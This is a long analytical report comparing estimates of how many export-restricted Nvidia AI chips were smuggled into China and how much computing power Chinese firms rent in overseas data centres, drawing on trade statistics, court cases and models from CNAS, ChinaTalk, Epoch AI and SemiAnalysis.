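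The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, citing the possible diversion of advanced computing equipment. The department can blacklist a company based on a judgement of risk, without having to prove an offence in court. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

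### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics can pick up smuggling that nobody has investigated, whereas individual cases depend on somebody getting caught. When a server travels from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs should record an import. Economists compare the two records, which they call mirror statistics, and look for goods that only one side reported.

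Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference of roughly $3.2 billion consistent with smuggling.

Sending controlled chips from Malaysia to China breaks American law, so the sender has good reason to keep the true destination off the Malaysian export papers. Selling such chips inside China is legal, as *Diversion and resale* points out, so the Chinese importer has much less reason to deceive customs. The chips would then show up in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

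Honest traders can produce the same pattern. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Shenzhen, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through a port or free-trade zone, and the two customs services may put the same server in different product categories. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add little to the price of a $250,000 server. Some of the servers were also probably legal, since many servers contain no controlled chip and Chinese companies could buy servers with Nvidia's H20 until April 2025.

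The origin rule can also hide smuggling. If someone smuggled a server assembled in Taiwan or the United States through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declared its origin truthfully, China would not count it as a Malaysian import, so it would not add to the gap. The $3.2 billion could therefore overstate or understate smuggling. A gap that opened only after the controls began, or only for the most expensive machines, would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than a two-year total.

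The figure is at least plausible given the court cases, in which the alleged sales by Earthmade and Supermicro total about $2.8 billion. The figure and that total may include some of the same servers, so they cannot be added together.

Earlier trade data on Malaysia are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. Traders may have been sending the computers on to China, but companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, and the export figures don't show how many of the computers stayed there.

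Records of individual shipments avoid the problem because they name the goods and the recipient. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies through two Asian countries, one of them Vietnam. This evidence is strong but covers very few chips.

### What Chinese records list

C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, combined shipment data with records from inside China. Its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

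One kind of evidence is direct purchases by universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without the usual credentials. This is among the best evidence available on where the chips go, because the buyers are Chinese institutions and the records come from the Chinese government. The records don't show how the chips entered the country or whether every contract ended in a delivery. Sellers may also have had stock from before the controls, although that could explain only the older models.

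Kondi's second pathway runs through trading companies in Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is less than half a per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. Kondi argues the findings almost certainly understate the trade, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly and, for the universities, covered only about six months. This is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the undercount unknown.

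The third pathway is Megaspeed's ownership. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ownership could explain why a company would be willing to divert chips, but it is not evidence that the company did.

### The grey market

Reporters have also interviewed chip vendors in China. Selling the chips is legal there, so vendors advertise openly and will discuss their business, which makes this market easier to study than most illicit ones. Epoch AI collects the main findings. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and interviewed 25 of them, many of whom said they had dozens of chips a month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and interviewed 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000 chips.

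The largest figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the roughly three months when Washington was blocking the H20. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China, so lawful imports can't explain its presence there. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

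Vendors may exaggerate their stock, and two of them may offer the same chips. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment left for China between late April and mid-May 2025, within the three months the Financial Times covered, and the newspaper repeatedly named Supermicro as a maker of the machines on sale. Up to half of the newspaper's $1 billion could therefore be the servers in the indictment. If so, the two sources support each other on whether chips arrived, but adding their figures together would count some hardware twice. Any total inferred from cases and vendor counts also depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

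### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, and when the New York Times investigated Megaspeed in 2025, the company again said there was no evidence that its chips had been smuggled to China. The Supermicro plea has since made the general claim untenable. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Nvidia has repeatedly said it cannot see where hardware goes after leaving authorised channels. If so, the claim carried little weight even before the plea, because Nvidia would not have had evidence of diversion it could not see.

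In December 2026 Nvidia replied to Reuters about the Megaspeed records, saying, "Our policy is to comply with export control restrictions". It said it was cooperating with congressional investigations, was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to that company. The reply did not address whether chips had reached China.

No court has found that Nvidia broke the rules or knew of any diversion. Two inquiries may clarify what it knew. The Russian magazine Expert (2026) reports that Nvidia's board opened an independent review on 9 November, shortly before Jensen Huang briefly resigned as chief executive, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, is examining whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

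## How many chips have been smuggled in all?

Published totals range from about 25,000 chips, a mid-2025 estimate by American officials, to well over a million, one reading of a figure that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in late 2026. Three models with published inputs fall in between. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated 660,000 over the same period. Each model starts from the cases and vendor interviews that prosecutors and reporters have made public, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling that makes up most of its total.

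### The CNAS model: vendors times sales

The CNAS model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) is built around multiplying the number of vendors in China who sell controlled chips by the number of chips each one sells.

Grunewald and Fist based their number of vendors on the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70, which roughly matched their own search of the Chinese sites Baidu, JD.com and Taobao. Some vendors may run several storefronts or have nothing to sell, while the biggest dealers may not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist therefore used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors.

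Sales per vendor are much less certain. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, but also mentioned single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Grunewald and Fist chose a range from 17 chips a month (about 200 a year) to 1,000 a month.

A hand calculation comes close to the full simulation's median of 140,000 chips. For ranges this lopsided, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top. That gives about 75 vendors selling about 130 chips a month each, or roughly 117,000 chips a year. The simulation's 90% interval ran from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

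Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about sales per vendor. Even with an exact count of vendors, the hand calculation would give an interval of about 21,000 to 650,000 chips (treating the sales range as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, as Epoch AI does). The bottom of the sales range is also the average in the news reports. If 70 vendors each sold 200 chips, the total would be 14,000, a tenth of the published median. Grunewald and Fist chose a higher range because a few very large dealers could sell far more than all the small ones combined. They acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the typical vendor look bigger than it is. There is no data on which effect is stronger.

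Grunewald and Fist's simulation also allows for smuggling by cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, which would order chips directly from a server maker, keep some in their data centres as cover and send the rest to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small vendors mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that the cloud companies did too, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

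The 20% now looks low, at least for 2025. In the two largest suspected cases, Supermicro's Company-1 and Megaspeed, the companies placed big orders and claimed to need the chips themselves. Megaspeed's missing chips come to 37% of its imports, just below the bottom of the assumed range. But adding the cloud companies' chips to the vendors' sales may count some chips twice, because a front company in Malaysia could be supplying a vendor in Shenzhen.

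As a check, Grunewald and Fist collected 132 online listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400, which implies around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings are likely fake. It also measures stock on one date, while the model estimates sales over a year, so the similar size of the two numbers is only weak support for the model's estimate.

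A month after the CNAS paper, Bloomberg published the much lower official American estimate that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The story, summarised in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), was about Chinese plans to install 115,000 H100s and H200s in data centres in the western region of Xinjiang. Bloomberg's sources, who included people familiar with American investigations, doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000 such chips.

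That figure seems too low given what prosecutors have since alleged. They allege that a Supermicro customer sent $510 million of servers on to China in the spring of 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars, those servers would contain about 16,000 chips. It would be odd if one buyer had supplied, in a few weeks, nearly two thirds of all the chips ever smuggled into China. The officials were probably counting only the chips they could document, and they had few people to do this. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

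Grunewald and Fist also say their estimate may be too high, because they modelled how large-scale smuggling could succeed and paid less attention to how it could fail.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e is the sum of the CNAS median for 2024 (140,000) and the median of ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 (312,000).

The 2024 figure is slightly too high, and adding the medians makes the total slightly too low. ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would not bother with old models. But CNAS had assumed that about a third of the chips were older and weaker than the H100, and Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100e. Adding medians gives too low a total when the distributions have long upper tails, as these do. The CNAS and ChinaTalk chip counts have medians of 136,000 and 216,000, which add up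 to 352,000. When Epoch AI combined the two distributions, the median was 378,000.

After the Supermicro charges became public in March 2026, ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median by 30%, or 72,000 H100e, which is about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the whole case. The chips in the indictment had entered China before the charges became public, so a sufficient allowance for undetected smuggling would already have covered much of the case, and the median should have moved less. The size of the increase suggests that the allowance was too small. It may still be too small, because more large cases have emerged since ChinaTalk published its estimate in April 2026.

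ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is too narrow, given how far a single case can move the estimate. Its top is only about three times its bottom, compared with almost seven times in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and about 45 times in the CNAS estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk had no count of vendors or shipments for 2025 that would justify so much more confidence.

### Epoch AI's count from the export side

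Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and from chips on sale in China. The first estimate starts from a database of twelve alleged cases totaling 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of that, or about 90%, so an error in either one could change the estimate more than the other ten cases combined.

Epoch AI makes two main corrections to the allegations. It lowers the total by assuming that about 80% of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate (90% interval 61% to 94%), and raises it by assuming that the public has heard about only some of the smuggling (median detection rate 25%). The table shows simple arithmetic with the full 282,000, not Epoch AI's own output.

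| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled in all (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 | 902,000 |
| 60% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.60 | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

Lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds about 1.35 million H100e to the estimate, while raising it to 80% removes only 620,000, so the estimate has a long upper tail.

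Epoch AI's own median for the export side is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This is well below the table's 902,000, mainly because some of the diverted or missing chips may never have reached China. The middle of Epoch AI's range is three quarters for the Supermicro servers and half for Megaspeed's missing chips. Counting only those shares cuts the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same arithmetic then gives about 610,000. The rest of the difference is probably because this calculation uses only middle values and ignores the shapes of the distributions.

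Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% with a median of 25% in its main text and 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5% in a note. The choice of range barely affects the high estimates of the total, because both ranges start at 10%, but the low estimates in the table are a third higher with an upper limit of 60% than with one of 80%.

Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its export-side estimate does not support that much confidence, since it gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips and only half of the Supermicro servers went to China, the known cases would total about 100,000 H100e, and less if some of the allegations are false.

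### Is a quarter a fair guess for the detection rate?

Epoch AI drew on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It prefers these to figures for drug smuggling because investigators who catch an exporter can trace its earlier shipments, while police who seize a drug cargo learn much less about previous ones.

The rate for chips may be lower, because tax inspectors can demand a company's books, while BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China. Charges also take a long time. Epoch AI points to the gap between the BIS hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so other investigations of shipments in 2025 may still be secret. Detection can also depend on luck. Taiwanese authorities came across one alleged scheme during a drug investigation. They have accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers with B300 chips, and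 74 of the servers reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The case is still before the courts.

However, the size of the schemes suggests that the model's detection rate may be too low. The model needs the share of smuggled chips that the public knows about, but a rate borrowed from fraud may describe the share of offenders who get caught. If large schemes are easier to spot, investigators could catch a quarter of the smugglers and still find well over half the chips. Two cases dominate the database, which fits that view but would also fit a market in which several other operations of the same size remain hidden.

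Another weakness is that each new case raises the estimate by more than its own size. Epoch AI's database predates the charges against Earthmade Computer in October 2026. At about $25,000 a chip, the price implied by one case in the database, Earthmade's $300 million of servers would hold around 12,000 H100s. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, entering them in the formula adds 38,000 H100e to the total, which implies that another 26,000 remain undetected. But if the charges are true, Earthmade's chips were already in China when Epoch AI made its estimate, so they could just as well be part of the undetected smuggling it had already counted. In that case the total stays the same and the detection rate goes up.

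### The resale side and the blend

Epoch AI adapts the CNAS multiplication to estimate how many smuggled chips are resold in China. It uses the same 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on vendor numbers. It also uses the CNAS range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per vendor each year. For the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, it raises the upper limit to a rate of about 40,000 a year to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era. It then adjusts the result upward to include chips that bypass the vendors, with a median assumption that 82% of smuggled chips pass through them. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

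Epoch AI's estimate differs from CNAS's mainly in how far it assumes vendors' sales rise and fall together. If a simulation draws one average and applies it to every vendor, the whole market can come out very small or very large, so the interval is very wide. If it draws each vendor's sales separately, the high and low draws cancel out and the interval is very narrow. Epoch AI considers both unrealistic, so it gives the vendors a shared component for market-wide conditions and lets each one vary around it. This is a sensible compromise, but the strength of the shared component is another judgement that strongly affects the width of the interval.

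Epoch AI then combines the two sides by drawing a value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the export side because its figures come from specific cases. The combined median is about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined estimate is above 615,000, the midpoint between the export side's median of 530,000 and the resale side's median of 700,000, even though the average favours the export side. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, so a very high draw on one side pulls the average up a lot. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two draws are rarely extreme together. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either side.

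Averaging the two sides makes sense if they are independent measurements whose errors partly cancel, but less sense if one method is wrong and nobody knows which. Epoch AI could instead have chosen one side at random for each draw, which would have put the lower limit between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e and the upper limit between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. That wider range, very roughly 200,000 to 2 million, describes the uncertainty better.

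The two sides use largely different evidence, since the five cases that appear in both databases amount to only about 9,000 H100e. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that the estimates are right, though intervals this wide would probably have overlapped anyway. The three groups' estimates are much less independent of one another. ChinaTalk reused the CNAS result for 2024, Epoch AI reused the CNAS vendor ranges, and all three draw on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024.

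The table gives the medians and 90% intervals in H100e.

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Most of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from 2025, where they disagree about both the number and the type of chips. Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips to ChinaTalk's 216,000, and it thinks about half of them were Blackwells, each worth around 2.5 H100s. If Epoch AI's 280,000 chips had ChinaTalk's mix, they would be worth about 400,000 H100e, so the mix explains a little under half of the 168,000 difference. The Blackwell hardware that Bloomberg later traced to Shanghai supports Epoch AI's view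 that Blackwells were smuggled, but it doesn't confirm how many.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) claimed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) repeated the figure. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a database that tracks AI chips from production to destination, and excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American rules.

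A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how many watts each one uses. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis probably used only the chip's power rating, which is up to 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 for a B200. A data centre needs more power per chip because its servers also contain processors, network equipment and fans. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at about a quarter of 600 kilowatts, or roughly 2,100 watts per chip. The third row below assumes that an H200 also needs twice its rating once the rest of the server is included.

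| Assumption | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H200, chip only | 700 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| All B200, chip only | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |
| All H200, with the rest of the server | 1,400 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| All Blackwell, in full racks | 2,100 | 720,000 | 1.8 million |

Only the H200 figure that includes the rest of the server falls within Epoch AI's interval. But SemiAnalysis's total presumably runs to late 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025, Epoch AI's median would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026. Epoch AI was unsure whether the pace would hold, since the authorities had broken up several large operations and Washington had loosened the rules on paper. If the 1.5 gigawatts covered whole servers, with the power split evenly between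 H200s and Blackwells, the total would be about 1.4 million H100e, which is higher than the extended median but well within its uncertainty. If the 1.5 gigawatts covered the chips alone, the total would be two to three times the extended median, and the three models would have missed most of the smuggling.

The November article did not settle which reading is right. Tom's Hardware notes that SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number of chips, the split between generations, or how it calculated their power. SemiAnalysis also said that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion, but Thomas points out in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit* that it offered no evidence for this.

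Still, a database of production and deliveries could be an independent check on the three models, because it does not depend on how many vendors reporters found in 2024 or on a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion. But if SemiAnalysis assigns chips to China because it cannot place them anywhere else, it would count chips as smuggled when they are actually in data centres in other countries that it doesn't know about.

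## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad?

Chinese companies can rent banned chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. Estimates based on reported deals and known data centres put the rented total between 670,000 and 1.2 million H100e. That is more than China has bought legally and in the same range as the estimates for smuggling. Cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, so these figures are partly guesswork.

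### How renting works

Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a Chinese company rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, this gave the company about 2,400 chips without importing any. In March 2025 four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model, which the engineers planned to bring home.

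The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought would attract less scrutiny. The data centre's customer list would then have shown a Malaysian name.

Tan (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes two other deals in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion agreement gave Tencent the use of 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. The two deals come to roughly 6,000 and 37,500 H100e. Many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years.

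Several companies can stand between Nvidia and the final user. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had a deal to supply computing power to ByteDance and was relying on about $500 million in bank credit for the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

### Why renting was generally lawful

American export controls restrict the movement of goods, and renting a chip does not involve moving it. BIS's rule of October 2023 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that only rents time on it. Companies acted as if it was not.

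Tan notes that BIS could in theory have attached conditions to export licences. But until November 2026 sellers could ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand without a licence, so there was usually no licence to attach conditions to. Renting chips in Virginia was also lawful, because chips in an American data centre never leave the country.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales by country and could have added conditions on renting. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS treat remote use as an export. The first version stalled in the Senate, and the second was still pending there in August 2026.

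Some limits did apply. The law firm Freshfields notes that certain dealings need a licence from the Treasury's sanctions office, which can restrict what a data centre offers. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that BIS may also have authority over a cloud service if American citizens or companies help sell it. And when the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, it warned American companies to take steps to keep their customers from using American chips to train Chinese models.

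Tan suggests that Washington may have had reasons to leave the gap open. American intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese AI from what Chinese companies do on American cloud services. American companies keep the business, and the government can still threaten to close the gap, a threat it can carry out only once. Those who want the gap closed reply that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but let companies rent out its computing power.

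In August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, found this unusual because renting was not illegal. Three months later BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for chips sent to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. BIS now also says the 2023 rule already banned such rentals where a Chinese company is the data centre's main user, with a threshold of 50%. Nvidia may have seen the risk, since it had reportedly already told its data centre customers to give Chinese companies no more than 49% of their capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). Still, BIS's reading is hard to reconcile with the fact that it watched this market grow for three years without enforcing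 the supposed ban.

### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance restating its 2023 licence requirement for chip sales to buyers with a Chinese parent, as National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains. Many news outlets reported the guidance as a new ban on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. BIS had moved part of the 2023 requirement into the section of the regulations that held the diffusion rule, and when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some sellers concluded that the older requirement no longer applied either. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also call the guidance a clarification.

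The guidance applied to chips that Chinese companies owned abroad. It did not restrict renting, and it let data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using the chips they had.

The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the confusion is disputed. McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying Blackwells this way, "very likely at scale". NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Some Trump administration officials denied there had been any gap in the rules. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the gap lasted 18 months, but only about 12 and a half months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

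Nvidia's accounts make the industry source's guess plausible. Customers headquartered in China spent $12.4 billion with Nvidia in the six months to July 2026. If $10 billion of that went on Blackwell servers abroad, it would have bought about 225,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100e, at the prices in the Supermicro case. The $10 billion is a generous assumption, because the $12.4 billion also includes any sales to Chinese server makers that have customers in other countries.

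### Four ways to estimate the total

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper and a lower bound on the amount. The upper bound is every AI chip sold, minus those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | 16 million |
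| Remove chips set aside for the leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

The result, 9 million H100e, is the total computing power on the open rental market, so Chinese companies could be using that much only if they rented all of it.

For the lower bound, King adds up the rentals reported in news investigations, press releases and earnings calls, which come to about 670,000 H100e. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate.

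In April 2026 ChinaTalk published a simulation of how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, with a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The most important project was a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle, an American cloud company, runs for ByteDance. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count is public, while the ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres came from tender documents and press reports. The simulation then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

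The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies would be renting about 1 million H100e by the end of the year and 2.8 million a year later, had the rules stayed the same. It put the rented share of all Chinese computing power at 24% and 31%, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. In November ChinaTalk replaced its April estimate with a new model that put the share at about a fifth. The share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the rented share at about 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

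| Source | Rented H100e | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | not given |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 37% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | about 1 million | 24% |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | not given | about 30% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | a fifth of all, a third of what can train the most advanced models |

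### Why the figures differ

Apart from King's ceiling, the estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad are close together, but the shares of China's total run from a fifth to more than a third. Most of that spread comes from different estimates of the total. ChinaTalk's April count put it at 2.8 million H100e. The Institute for Progress puts it at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 6 million, since they put 1.2 million at a fifth of the total. One million rented H100e would be 36% of the first total, 22% of the second and 17% of the third.

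Some totals for China leave out rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of the country's computing power. This implies a total of about 2 million H100e from legal purchases, smuggling and domestic production. Adding a million rented H100e would raise the total to about 3 million and lower the smuggled share to a little over a fifth.

ChinaTalk's share is higher, at a third, because its November model leaves out chips in clusters of 2,000 or fewer, which it counts as too small for the most advanced training. This cuts the total from about 6 million H100e to 3.6 million but removes few rented chips, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. Hutong's 30% could be a share of either kind of total, since Wang's published remarks do not describe her method.

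Nobody can narrow the estimates much further, mainly because some customers are undisclosed. King's upper bound is 13 times her lower bound because she cannot tell who rents the chips that make up the difference. ChinaTalk uses its multiplier to account for undisclosed rentals, much as Epoch AI uses a detection rate to account for undetected smuggling. The undiscovered share should be smaller for renting than for smuggling, because large rentals need a building, a power supply and lenders, and until November nobody had much legal reason to hide them. Small rentals are harder to detect. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds, which are smaller companies specialising in AI chips, for capacity, but does not know how many neoclouds agreed.

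The agreement among these estimates around 1 million H100e is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they draw on many of the same news reports and, in several cases, on Epoch AI's data. Most of them would therefore omit any large customer that reporters missed.

### What is on the ground

Johor, across the water from Singapore, is the centre of this rental trade. Electricity is fairly cheap there and several undersea cables land nearby. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and by ChinaTalk's count, three in Johor hold about 94% of the computing power at those sites. DayOne owns two of the three, and Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs, owns the other. Most of the remaining computing power is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

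The 94% figure covers only Epoch AI's list, which probably misses a good deal. The Institute for Progress thinks that only about three quarters of China's rented computing power is in South-East Asia. Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider and Moonshot's search for clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe suggest that the market extends beyond South-East Asia.

Not all of Johor's data centres are for Chinese customers. Malaysia had 55 operating data centres in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), and Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the main clients of the country's builders. But DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from what it calls "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. That is good evidence that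 one Chinese company dominates the two largest Johor sites, although we can't tell from a share of revenue how many chips the sites hold or who owns them.

The sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants gained about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's November figure leaves about 500,000 H100e at the start of the year, half of ChinaTalk's April median. King's May figure of 670,000 fits this growth better than the April median does. ChinaTalk's April simulation may have counted some clusters at their planned size instead of their current size.

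Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that Chinese cloud companies' overseas leasing would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which suggests they lease just under 2 gigawatts now. If all of that powered AI servers, it could run 1.4 million H200s, or enough Blackwells to provide about 2.4 million H100e. The true figure should be lower because the leases also cover ordinary servers and halls that are still empty, but this rough check gives some reason to think that the estimate of 1.2 million is too low rather than too high.

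Chinese companies wanted to rent more, but two deals fell through. In one, Tencent was reportedly going to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle pulled out in early November after American officials raised concerns. If the chips were Blackwells, they would have added about 250,000 H100e, a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for rented computing power.

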